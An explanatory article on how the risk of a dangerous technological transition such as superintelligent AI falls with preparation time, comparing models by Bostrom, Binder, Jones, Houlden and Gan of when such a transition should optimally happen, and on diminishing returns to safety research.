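# How the risk of a dangerous technological transition falls with preparation time, and what that implies for its date

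## Waiting, preparing and the danger of the transition itself

Some technologies may be at their most dangerous when people first build or release them. Most of the literature on this concerns superintelligent AI, meaning a machine much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. If its builders fail to give such a machine goals compatible with human survival, they may get no chance to correct the mistake. In this section, a *transition* is the first building or release of a technology that may cause an irreversible catastrophe at that point. The people who will make a transition can usually lower its danger beforehand by studying the technology, testing parts of it and drawing up rules for its use. This preparation takes time, which is a reason to delay the transition.

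While the world prepares, wars, pandemics and asteroids remain threats, and the benefits of the technology are delayed. People who die in the meantime never receive them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts the number of people who die each day of disease, ageing and other misfortunes at 170,000, a toll he thinks a successful superintelligence could greatly reduce. Preparation makes the transition itself safer, but waiting prolongs exposure to these other dangers, so whether one date is better than all others depends largely on how quickly preparation reduces the risk.

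The danger is usually an existential catastrophe, which *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), uses a slightly broader definition. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, he also included an irreversible collapse of civilisation and an inescapable worldwide tyranny.

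### State risk and step risk

A *state risk* comes from being in a certain situation, and it accrues for as long as the situation lasts. A *step risk*, often called a "transition risk", comes from moving to a new situation, and those who make the move incur it once. According to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the distinction appears to go back to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), though there are some earlier mentions. Ord also uses the distinction in *The Precipice*.

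Bostrom illustrates both kinds of risk with a patient who has advanced coronary artery disease and must decide whether to have bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient may live for some months. The chance of a fatal heart attack on any one day is small but accumulates over time, which makes it a state risk. The operation carries a step risk, a much higher chance of death within a few hours, but if it succeeds the patient gains many years in better health. The patient may also have reason to delay the operation, for instance if a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. Bostrom offers this comparison in place of Russian roulette, to which several writers have likened building superintelligence. Unlike someone who can stay safe by declining to play roulette, the heart patient is still ill after declining surgery.

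The standard technological example of a state risk is the nuclear arsenal. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that the cumulative probability of a nuclear war grows over the years, as does that of a large asteroid strike. His example of a step risk is the creation of the first superintelligence, where the danger spikes during the event or just after it.

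There is some reason to end any state risk as soon as possible, since each further year adds to the total risk. For step risks, according to the EA Forum entry, there is no general presumption for or against delay, and whether to postpone the step or hurry depends on the particulars. Superintelligence is a difficult case because both considerations apply to building it. Building it is a step risk, but an aligned superintelligence (one whose goals agree with those of humanity) might end many state risks.

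McAleese goes further and holds that total existential risk would probably stop growing after the transition, either because the catastrophe had happened or because an aligned superintelligence could remove every remaining danger. He derives the latter claim from the definition of superintelligence, but it is still a strong assumption, and it does not carry over to other technologies. Humanity survived the invention of nuclear weapons, but they remain a danger that did not exist before. If a successful transition leaves the old state risks in place, or adds new ones, there is less to lose by waiting than the heart patient's example suggests, because an earlier transition would not end those risks sooner.

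### The risk-reduction curve

T is the number of years of preparation between now and the transition. The *risk-reduction curve*, p(T), is the probability that the transition ends in catastrophe if it happens after T years. Its value at T = 0, written p0, is the risk if the transition happens now. The *success probability*, q(T), is one minus p(T).

The *background hazard*, λ, is the yearly chance of losing what is at stake while waiting, from causes other than the transition. If λ is constant, the chance of getting through a wait of T years is e^(−λT), and the chance of getting through both the wait and the transition is e^(−λT)q(T). The *value of going without*, u, is the worth of a world that never makes the transition, as a share of the worth of one that makes it successfully. Someone who must choose between going now and never going, and who counts a catastrophe as worth nothing, should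 go if today's chance of success is greater than u.

The simplest assumption is that risk falls in a straight line as preparation time increases. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He chose a value between the risk with no alignment work, which he thinks might be 90% or more, and Ord's estimate of 10% for this century, which already allows for a good deal of work. McAleese then supposes that each year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so that it would be close to zero after some fifty years. He calls these figures very uncertain and claims only that they are roughly the right size.

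Most formal work instead uses an exponential curve, p(T) = p0·e^(−rT), in which the risk falls by the same proportion each year and r is the rate of the fall. The linear and exponential curves can be so close in the first few years that an observer could hardly tell which one the risk was following, yet diverge later. If both start at 50% and fall by one percentage point in the first year, which makes r about 2%, then after fifty years the linear risk is zero and the exponential risk is still 18%.

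No one can measure the curve through repeated experiments. As Ord told Fitch, estimating a one-percent chance that way might take a thousand trials, with ten failures among them, and an existential catastrophe does not permit even one failure. Any value of p(T) for such a transition is therefore a judgement based on the available evidence.

### Two standards of value

Both λ and u depend on what one thinks is at stake, and writers on the subject use two standards. Under the *impersonal* standard, what matters is the chance that humanity reaches a good long-run future, including people who do not yet exist. Under the *person-affecting* standard, what matters is the interests of people now alive, which in practice means how long and how well they can expect to live. Bostrom uses the person-affecting standard in his 2026 paper and leaves the impersonal one for later work. In his earlier essay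 *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that, for someone who gives equal weight to all future lives, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

The background hazard shows the gap between the standards most clearly. Bostrom takes the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today to be 40 years, which corresponds to a constant hazard of 2.5% a year. For humanity as a whole, McAleese cites Ord's estimate that total natural existential risk is about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year. The first hazard is 25,000 times the second. The table applies both hazards to the same curve, which starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 10% a year, an illustrative figure that isn't anyone's estimate.

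| Years of preparation | Risk of the transition, p(T) | Chance that a person now alive survives the wait and the transition (λ = 2.5%) | Chance that humanity survives both (λ = 0.0001%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 64% | 82% |
| 30 | 2% | 46% | 98% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 8% | over 99.9% |

For the person, waiting about ten years is clearly better than going at once, and waiting thirty years is slightly worse. For humanity, the chance is still rising with a wait of a century, and whether it ever peaks depends on how the fall in risk compares with λ. However, the last column makes waiting look better than it is, because it includes only natural hazards. Ord told Fitch that he thinks the risks humanity poses to itself have exceeded the natural ones since the invention of the atomic bomb. Adding nuclear war and engineered pandemics to λ would shorten the best wait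 for humanity, though it would very probably still be longer than the best wait for the individual.

The value of going without the technology differs just as much. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). If people would otherwise have 40 years left on average, u is 40/1,400, a little under 3%, so making the transition immediately lengthens the average life as long as the risk of universal death is below 97%.

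This threshold is so high almost entirely because it is based on a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life. Then u is 40/60, and the highest acceptable risk is one in three. The calculation also counts every year of life as equally valuable, but Bostrom observes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. Anyone who shares that reluctance has a higher u than the life expectancies alone imply.

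On the impersonal standard, u depends on what future humanity could have if it never built the technology. If the background hazard never falls, humanity without the technology is certain to die out eventually, and its future is worth almost nothing compared with a success lasting many millions of years. If people could make themselves secure by other means, u may be large, and the position that superintelligence should never be built depends on something like this being true.

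### What counts as preparation

T is measured in years, but time alone does not make the transition safer. "More preparation" can mean more *calendar time*, more *cumulative research effort*, or more *experience with the technology*, and a policy may provide one of these without the others.

A delay directly adds calendar time, which some useful work needs whatever the budget. Experiments must run their course, for example, and a legislature has to debate a law before passing it. Research effort is the total work that people put in, and it can grow without any delay. Over ten years, a thousand researchers put in ten times the effort of a hundred. McAleese expects a larger field to reduce the risk faster because many people can work on separate parts of the problem at once, but he warns that output per researcher may fall as the field grows, and that the easier problems get solved first.

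Researchers who work on AI safety long before the transition have little experience with the systems that will matter, or with anything close to them. They have to guess which kinds those will be, and an experiment on the wrong kind may be of little use. McAleese therefore thinks a year of work is likely to be worth more when the first superintelligence is near than when it is far off. Bostrom considers the period after a fully capable system exists but before its makers release it. He expects safety to improve much faster then than at any earlier stage, because researchers could run the real system under constraints and examine how it behaves.

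Two policies could each delay a transition by five years. Under one, a government bans all work on advanced systems today and lifts the ban five years later. Under the other, developers build the system and then hold it back for five years while they test it. The research effort could be equal if the government paid for enough theoretical work during its ban, but developers would gain far more experience with advanced systems under the second policy. A curve that plots risk against T alone gives the same risk for both policies. This is harmless as long as effort and experience grow in step with calendar time, but much of the disagreement about delay concerns cases where they do not.

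### One date and one decision-maker

Models of this kind usually assume that the transition happens on a single day. Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence may not arrive that way and could come through many small advances and releases spread across the economy. He keeps the single launch because it makes the structure of the problem easier to see, and he expects the main considerations to apply in more complicated cases. That seems reasonable for the trade-off between risk now and exposure later, but less clearly so for the step risk. A gradual arrival might let people notice a failure while they can still reverse it, and part of the danger would then behave more like a state risk.

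Fixing a date in advance also means disregarding what people learn along the way. If tests can show how dangerous a system is, a rule like "release if the tests go well, otherwise keep working" will do better than any fixed date, provided those in charge follow it.

The other simplification is that somebody chooses T. Even if everyone agreed on p(T), they would not all want the same T. As Bostrom notes, the old and the gravely ill are more likely to die during a delay, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose from a failed transition. On the person-affecting standard, both groups should therefore prefer an earlier date than people who are young and comfortable. No single authority decides between these groups. Bostrom thinks that when superintelligence becomes possible depends mostly on technical difficulty and on investment driven by intense competition. He sees more room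 for deliberate choice afterwards, when a company or government already has a working system and must decide how long to hold it back.

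## When a best date exists

An *interior optimum* is a best date that lies at some finite time in the future. One exists when the gain in safety from another year of preparation at first exceeds the expected loss from another year's exposure to the background hazard, and later falls below it. Not every combination of risk curve, λ and u produces one.

### The value of one more year

If a successful transition is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and λ is constant, the transition contributes e^(−λT)q(T) to the value of the plan. This is the chance of getting through both a wait of T years and the transition.

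The years of waiting are worth something too. Under a constant hazard, the prospect of going without the technology is equally good at every date one lives to see, so from any such date onwards it is worth u. Seen from today, the part of that prospect beyond year T is worth e^(−λT)u, and the first T years make up the rest, u(1 − e^(−λT)). The whole plan is therefore worth

V(T) = u(1 − e^(−λT)) + e^(−λT)q(T).

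Differentiating with respect to T gives

V'(T) = e^(−λT)[q'(T) − λ(q(T) − u)].

The factor in front is always positive, so waiting a little longer pays exactly when the bracket is positive:

q'(T) > λ(q(T) − u).

The left side is the yearly gain in the success probability, and the right side is the yearly net loss from waiting. Each year of waiting carries a probability λ of losing an opportunity worth q(T), but the year is worth λu to those who live through it. At an interior optimum the two sides are equal, and with further delay the gain drops below the loss.

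Bostrom's average person has a background hazard of 2.5% a year and a u of about 3%. If the transition has a 50% chance of success today, the right side is 0.025 × (0.50 − 0.03), or about 1.2 percentage points. A year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than that. On McAleese's straight line, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by one point a year, the gain is slightly too small, and it stays too small because the right side grows as q rises. The best date for this person is therefore today. For humanity, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, the right side never exceeds a tenth of a point, so the best plan on the same line is to wait the full fifty years until the risk is gone.

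McAleese suggests a rule of thumb that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of all other existential risks, and tends to increase it if the risk from AI is relatively low. This rule compares the sizes of the risks, whereas the condition above compares the yearly gain from delay with the yearly loss, so the two can give different answers. Suppose the transition carries a 50% risk, the background hazard is 0.1% a year, and preparation cuts the transition risk by only one part in two thousand each year. By McAleese's rule, delay would tend to reduce total risk, because the risk from AI is far larger than the others. But with u = 0, a year's delay adds 0.025 percentage points to the chance of success through preparation and removes 0.05 through the background hazard. The rule works when preparation removes a reasonable share of the risk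 each year, because a larger risk then falls by more.

### Two published models as special cases

In 2021 Damon Binder published a simple model of the trade-off that later writers on timing have built on. He assumes that the only goal is to reach a "win-state", in which an aligned superintelligence helps humanity achieve its full potential. Whatever happens before that state has no value, whether or not humanity ever reaches it, so u = 0 and the condition for waiting becomes q'(T)/q(T) > λ.

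In Bostrom's summary of Binder's result, the best date comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This rate of improvement is q'/q, the proportional growth of the success probability, not r, the proportional fall of the risk. Even if r stays at 10% a year, q'/q shrinks towards zero as the risk does, because removing a tenth of a small risk hardly changes the chance of success.

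Binder intended the model to cover other technologies besides AI, such as a geoengineering project that might permanently reduce the dangers of climate change but could cause a catastrophe of its own if those in charge handled it badly. He also argues that the model still applies when an attempt to build the technology might simply fail, as long as little is lost when it fails. A failed attempt then leaves everyone where they were, so the possibility of failure does not change whether trying is better than doing nothing.

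Bostrom's version maximises the expected remaining years of life of people now alive. He writes m0 for the yearly risk of death before the transition and m1 for the yearly risk after a successful one. A launch after T years then gives an expected

(1 − e^(−m0·T))/m0 + e^(−m0·T)q(T)/m1

years of life. The first term covers the years lived while waiting, and the second covers the years after a success. Dividing by 1/m1, the life expectancy after a success, turns this into V(T) with λ = m0 and u = m1/m0. So u is the ratio of mortality after the transition to mortality before it. The term λu is then just m1, or 1/1,400, which makes sense because a year of ordinary life is one year out of the 1,400 that a success would bring.

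### The exponential curve

If the risk falls exponentially, the yearly gain in the success probability is r times the risk that remains, so q' = rp. Putting this and q = 1 − p into the general condition gives rp > λ(1 − p − u). Collecting the terms in p, waiting pays as long as

p > λ(1 − u)/(λ + r).

The right side is a threshold, p*. If the risk starts above p*, the best plan is to wait until it has fallen to p* and then make the transition, which takes (1/r)·ln(p0/p*) years. The initial risk then affects only the length of the wait, so two worlds with the same λ, u and r should accept the same risk when they make the transition, even if one started at 90% and the other at 20%.

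With u = 0, the threshold is λ/(λ + r). Binder uses a background hazard λ of 0.1% a year and a risk that falls at a rate r of 10% a year, which gives a threshold of 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about 39 years to fall that far.

Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If r were 2% instead of 10%, for example, the threshold would be nearly 5%. The result also depends on his hazard λ of 0.1% a year, which is almost 10% a century and a thousand times Ord's estimate for natural risks. With natural risks alone, the threshold falls to 0.001% and the best wait, starting from a 50% risk, rises to about 108 years. The wait is less sensitive to λ than the threshold is, because it depends on the logarithm of λ. At r = 10%, dividing a small λ by ten divides the threshold by about ten but adds only 23 years to the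 wait.

Binder also derives an upper limit on the wait that holds for any risk curve, provided the background hazard never drops below a positive λ. The chance of getting through a wait of T years is then at most e^(−λT). If this is smaller than today's chance of success, q(0), going now is better, even if preparation would remove all of the risk. With u = 0, the best wait therefore cannot exceed ln(1/q(0))/λ. For an initial risk of 50%, the limit is about 690 years at a hazard of 0.1% and 28 years at 2.5%. The first limit rules out very little, but the second means that, under the person-affecting standard, waiting half a century cannot be best at that starting risk, however research progresses.

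### How long Bostrom's model says to wait

Bostrom states progress as a yearly percentage cut in the risk, g, and converts it with r = −ln(1 − g). In his notation, the best wait is

t* = (1/r)·ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

and if the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. The table applies the formula to an initial risk of 50%. Its last column gives the expected remaining life of an average person under the best plan, and launching at once would give 700 years.

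| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 700 |
| 3% | 4.4 years | 44% | 710 |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 774 |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 910 |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 1,231 |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1,330 |

The best wait gets longer and then shorter as progress gets faster. It peaks at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year. Bostrom notes this pattern and explains why the wait is short at both extremes. When progress is very slow, a year's delay adds so little safety that it is better to go ahead while more people are still alive to benefit. When progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes so small that waiting longer would barely reduce it.

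In the formula, a higher r has two opposing effects on the best date. It lowers the threshold p*, because each further year removes more risk and it is worth waiting for a safer launch. It also brings the risk down to any given threshold sooner. The first effect is stronger at low values of r, so raising r makes the best date later, until r is high enough for the second effect to dominate and make it earlier. From a starting risk of 50%, delay is worthwhile only if the risk falls by at least 2.3% a year.

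However, the length of the best wait is a poor guide to how much waiting helps. The best waits are similar in length whether preparation cuts the risk by 3% or 50% a year, but waiting adds only ten years to an expectation of 700 at the lower rate and more than 500 years at the higher rate. Going immediately instead of waiting 4.4 years is therefore a very small mistake if progress is slow, while skipping the similar wait when progress is fast gives up most of what preparation could have achieved.

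It is also not quite true that slow progress always favours going early. If the initial risk is so high that launching today is worse than never launching, slow progress makes for very long waits. With an initial risk of 99% that falls by 0.1% a year, Bostrom's model recommends waiting 58 years. With no progress at all, it recommends never launching. (One entry in his table appears to be a slip. For a risk of 95% falling by 1% a year, the table has 14.3 years, the same as for 80%, where the formula gives about 31.)

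### Discounting and the size of the prize

In all these figures, a year of life a thousand years from now counts as much as a year of life today. Bostrom also considers people who discount the future at a rate ρ, simply because it is further away. Discounting changes both parameters in the general condition. The effective hazard λ rises to m0 + ρ, because a delayed benefit loses value even for those who survive to receive it. The value of going without, u, rises to (m1 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ), because discounting shrinks the value of the distant future, where most of the benefit of success lies.

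A discount rate of 3% raises λ from 2.5% to 5.5% and u from 3% to 56%. The higher λ favours an earlier launch, but in this model the higher u has a larger effect in the opposite direction. For an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait lengthens from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

This can reverse if life after a success would be better as well as longer. When Bostrom counts each year after the transition as worth two ordinary years, the best wait in the 10% case is 6.7 years at a 3% discount rate and 5.7 years at 5%. An impatient person then has a reason to hurry, because quality of life would improve immediately after a success.

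In this model, no prize is large enough to justify launching immediately at every risk short of certain death. As the prize grows, u approaches zero and the threshold rises toward λ/(λ + r), which is Binder's formula, but never exceeds it. Without discounting, when a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely valuable success would shorten the best wait only from 9.4 to 9.1 years. A bigger prize makes an early success more valuable, but it also increases the loss from a failure that more preparation would have prevented. Once the prize is very large, only the probability of getting it matters, and that probability depends only on λ and the risk curve.

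### Cases without an interior optimum

**The risk is already below the threshold.** In Bostrom's model, the threshold is about 19% for a risk that falls by 10% a year. If the risk starts at 5%, the first year of waiting adds only half a point to the chance of success and loses about 2.3 points to exposure, so the best date is now.

**Gains are too slow from the start.** A 50% risk that falls by 1% a year is an example. For an exponential curve, the condition is the same inequality as in the previous case, solved for r instead of p0. The yearly gain on that curve only shrinks, so if waiting isn't worthwhile in the first year, it never will be. On other curves, the gain can grow later. If preparation achieves little for ten years and a great deal in the following five, an observer who looks only at the first year will wrongly conclude that waiting is pointless.

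**There is no background hazard.** If λ is zero and preparation keeps reducing the risk, however slightly, every date is worse than some later one, so no best date exists. Each postponement is an improvement, but someone who always postpones never carries out the transition and ends up with only the value of going without it. In practice there is always some hazard, and discounting has the same effect. Houlden (2024) points out in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* that a 1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes works in the calculation exactly like a 1% discount rate.

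**The background hazard falls fast enough by itself.** Suppose humanity is becoming safer for reasons unrelated to the transition, perhaps through arms control and better defences against pandemics. Each further year of preparation then removes less risk, but each year of waiting also adds less. With Binder's figures (u = 0, an annual hazard of 0.1% and a 50% risk that falls at 10% a year), the best wait is about 39 years. If the hazard also falls, at 5% a year, the best wait is about 78 years. If the hazard falls at 15% a year, all future hazard adds up to less than 1%, and waiting another year is better at every date because the extra preparation always removes more risk than the wait adds.

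Binder proves something like the converse. If the background hazard never drops below some positive level, humanity will certainly go extinct without the transition, so it should eventually attempt the transition however dangerous it is. This argument needs both a persistent hazard and u = 0. If the hazard dies away, humanity can expect to survive without the technology, and it is much harder to claim that such a future is worth nothing.

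A high u can also rule out the transition altogether, because waiting is better at every date if q(T) never rises above u. This happens in Bostrom's case of a 99% risk with no progress, since that risk exceeds the 97% limit that his life expectancies imply.

### Why the first-order condition is not enough

Setting the yearly gain equal to the yearly cost is a *first-order condition*. It finds dates at which a small change in either direction makes no difference, and such a date may be either the best or the worst one nearby. On a curve that starts slowly and then speeds up, the gain is at first below the cost and later rises above it. The date at which the two become equal is then the worst one nearby, because the transition would come after the years of small gains and just before the larger gains begin.

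The *second-order condition* excludes such dates. Differentiating V'(T) shows that a date where it is zero is a local maximum if q''(T) < λq'(T). This holds when the yearly gain, q'(T), is shrinking or is growing at a proportional rate below λ.

A local maximum need not be the best date overall. Binder acknowledges that his condition is only local and that the chance of survival may rise again after a long enough wait. When u = 0, this second rise is impossible if q is log-concave, meaning that q'/q falls throughout. Then q'/q can drop below λ only once, and waiting helps only before that date. Log-concavity is also sufficient when u is positive, as long as the risk never rises. The exponential curve is log-concave, so the threshold rule is safe there. Some other plausible curves are not, and research that must proceed in stages can produce two separate peaks.

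In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long society should use an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Using it for longer raises everyone's consumption but lowers the chance that anyone survives to enjoy it. He finds that society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. This first-order condition applies only if the best choice is to use the AI for a limited time, rather than never or forever.

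In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, and the figure rises as people get richer. With a yearly risk of 1%, the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long this takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, it takes 40 years, during which living standards rise 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. If wellbeing has an upper limit, it takes much less time: 4.5 years in one of Jones's cases, with a 4% chance of extinction.

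Under this condition, with a yearly risk of 2%, society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth five years of consumption. It is already worth six, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones emphasises how sensitive the result is to the risk, and says he invented both risk figures for illustration. The optimal period of use falls steeply but continuously as the risk rises. If each doubling of consumption counts equally, his formula gives about seven years of use at a yearly risk of 1.5%, and none from about 1.7% upwards.

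Jones's simple model has no choice of when to begin, because all of the growth and all of the danger arrive at once. Houlden adds that choice. In his version, the economy grows by 2% a year without AI, and society can pause before using AI while safety research lowers its yearly risk. A six-month pause that cuts this risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% makes society worse off in most of his cases, because it also delays the growth from AI. The pause helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer, and either society discounts the future at a low rate or the pause achieves the larger cut. At best, it raises the discounted value of the future by about 3%.

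Houlden then looked for the best length of pause, assuming that the AI's yearly risk falls exponentially during the pause. In his original table, a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quite fast and either the discount rate was low or extra consumption kept much of its value. He added a correction to the post in August 2025 because the code behind the table had found local optima instead of global ones. With the corrected code, some pause was best for certain parameter values. The post still includes the old table, whose conclusion that pauses are rarely worthwhile is probably too strong.

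The correction doesn't make clear exactly how the search went wrong, but Jones's model shows how easily a search can fail. Suppose the AI carries a yearly risk of 2%, at which the best policy is not to use it, and a pause lowers that risk by 10% a year. After one year the risk is 1.8%, which is still too high for any use, so the pause has brought no benefit. After about 1.8 years the risk falls below the limit of 1.7%, and every further month of pause makes the AI more useful. A program that starts from no pause and tests only slightly longer ones will stop there because none of them improves the result. A government that judges a pause by its first few months could make the same error.

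### When waiting also becomes safer

In the models with a constant background hazard, preparation makes the transition safer but does not reduce the danger of waiting. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a case where preparation reduces both dangers. In the model, an AI company pauses development while its current system remains in use, and the danger during the pause comes from that system. Safety research reduces this danger by the same proportion as the danger of later, stronger systems.

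Gan writes A for the total hazard still ahead if development continues, w for the monthly hazard of standing still, and m for the monthly rate at which research reduces both. A month of pause is then worth mA − w, the protection it adds minus the exposure it costs. He describes this as the condition of Binder and Bostrom, adapted to his setting. A pause of δ months lowers the total hazard by

[(1 − e^(−mδ))/m] × (mA − w).

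The second factor does not contain δ, so a longer pause increases whatever effect a short one has, good or bad. Within Gan's class of pauses, where the company afterwards resumes the same path of development, it is therefore always optimal either not to pause or to pause for as long as the rules allow. He sets the limit at the time a rival would need to catch up, about twelve months in his main scenario. In that scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. These numbers rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurements of how productive safety research is.

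Comparing Gan's result with Bostrom's helps to explain where interior optima come from. In Bostrom's model, people die of heart disease at the same rate however much alignment research is done, so the harm from waiting longer stays constant while the benefit shrinks, and eventually the two are equal. In Gan's model, both shrink together and never become equal. If the main danger of a delay is the misuse or failure of AI systems already in use, and safety research protects against that too, a moderate pause is less attractive than either a long one or none. Real delays probably involve both kinds of danger, in which case the constant part, however small, will eventually outweigh the benefit of waiting longer.

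Gan also warns against using the monthly comparison to choose between two starting dates that are far apart. The comparison shows whether to pause slightly earlier or later, but that choice requires adding up everything that happens between the two dates.

### Actors with hazards of their own

So far λ has described either the whole of humanity or an average person. Binder points out that most of those who might launch a superintelligence care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, than about humanity as a whole. Many events would destroy a particular government or company without ending the human race, so their λ is higher, which raises the threshold.

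Suppose r is 10% and u is 0. For humanity, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, the threshold is 1%. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war has a threshold of about 9%. If the risk starts at 50%, the government would wait 17 years instead of humanity's 39. A leader who expects to live another ten years, and cares only about living longer, has a λ of 10% and would accept a risk of 50% immediately. None of them is reckless by their own standards, and they may all agree about how dangerous the technology is.

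Binder concludes that publishing safety research may raise the overall danger. A technique that lowers the risk for everyone may bring it below a self-interested actor's threshold for launching while it is still above the threshold for humanity, and the actor then launches. He calls this a risk compensation effect, similar to the worry that drivers with better brakes will drive faster.

Sharing a technique that lowers the risk does harm only if something would have stopped the government in the example from launching without it. Suppose the risk is 12% and the technique would halve it. Without the technique, the government waits a little under three years, until the risk has fallen to 9%, and then launches anyway. With it, the government launches now at 6%, which is earlier but safer. The launch at 9% could be prevented by a treaty, a more careful rival who gets there first, or the end of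 the crisis that made the government so fearful. If the crisis ended unexpectedly after two years, the risk without the technique would still be 9.8%, so the government would not yet have launched. With its own hazard back to 0.1%, it would now want to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

A technique that reduces the risk once brings every actor closer to launching. But research that speeds up later progress raises r, which lowers everyone's threshold because even a self-interested actor then gains more by waiting another year.

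## Diminishing returns to preparation

If risk falls exponentially with preparation time, the tenth year of preparation removes the same share of the remaining risk as the first. A research field of constant size will probably not sustain that rate. Researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, so later results take more work. Researchers working at the same time also duplicate one another's work. If ten teams each choose at random among ten promising approaches, they will try 6.5 of them on average, and ten more teams will raise that to only 8.8.

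More time reduces duplicated work, because a small field working for many years can read its own earlier results, while a large field working for one year cannot. More time does not keep the easy problems from running out, because that depends on the total work people have done, whether it took them five years or fifty.

### A problem of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows in advance how much work it would take to make a superintelligence safe. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014), the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt models such a problem as having some difficulty D. Spending D units of resources solves it completely, and spending less achieves nothing. The model is meant for questions like how to build an economical fusion reactor, where even the order of magnitude of D is unclear.

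Someone this ignorant has no reason to expect D between 1,000 and 2,000 units any more than between 100,000 and 200,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore treats every doubling as equally likely to contain D, between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance of success after spending z units is then

log(z/x)/log(y/x).

Suppose the problem needs at least 1,000 and at most a million researcher-years. That range contains about ten doublings, and each adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. The first doubling takes 1,000 researcher-years and the last takes 500,000. The value of one more researcher-year therefore falls in inverse proportion to the total already done.

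These odds apply before anyone starts work. If researchers have spent 32,000 researcher-years without finding a solution, and would have recognised one, they can rule out the lower half of the range (on a logarithmic scale). The next doubling of effort then has a 20% chance of success instead of 10%, but it takes another 32,000 researcher-years.

A related model has no upper limit on difficulty. It uses a Pareto distribution, which Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for the difficulty of building a general-purpose AI. If the problem is still unsolved after z units of work, one more unit solves it with probability α/z, where α is a constant. If it is still unsolved after z0 units, the chance that it remains unsolved after z units is (z0/z)^α. With α = 1, doubling the total work done halves that chance. Returns diminish as 1/z in both models, but some chance of failure always remains in this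 one, whereas in the first the problem is certain to be solved by the time spending reaches y.

Both models are meant for cases where people know little about the task, and Cotton-Barratt describes cases where people know enough to reject them. A task may include a predictable part that takes 1,000 units, so that smaller efforts achieve nothing. Or a slow, repetitive method may be sure to work after 100,000 units, so the chance of success jumps at that point. In either case, the last part of the work can be worth far more than the part before it.

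### A field with many problems

Preparation for a transition usually involves many problems. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4* of the same series, argues that such fields follow a "law of logarithmic returns", in which each doubling of total resources brings the same benefit. He means this as a good first approximation, like Moore's law.

The argument assumes that the difficulties of the problems are spread over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones. If people solve the easiest first, solving the problems of difficulty around 1,000 takes ten times as much work as solving those around 100, for a similar benefit. Cotton-Barratt finds that returns are still roughly logarithmic when researchers know nothing about difficulty and spread their effort evenly over every open problem. In his example there are 100 problems, each 5% harder than the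 last. As total effort rises from 200 units to 1,000, the value of extra work falls to about a quarter of what it was, compared with a fifth under exactly logarithmic returns. Returns diminish a little more slowly because the remaining effort is divided among fewer problems as some are solved, but he doubts that this happens in real fields, where research tends to open up new questions.

The evidence comes from other fields and is suggestive at best. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly despite exponentially growing spending, though he notes that running out of easy discoveries may not fully explain this. He also cites Roland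 Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. Under a square-root relation, quadrupling the effort doubles the output, so returns diminish more slowly. The square-root relation may be the better guide for safety research on a technology that does not exist yet, if counting contributors is a fair way to measure progress.

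Charitable funders have also used gentler curves. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the foundation Open Philanthropy treated returns to its own grantmaking as logarithmic by default, which means that doubling the money halves the value of the next dollar. For the charity evaluator GiveWell, it used a curve on which doubling the money lowers that value by about 23%.

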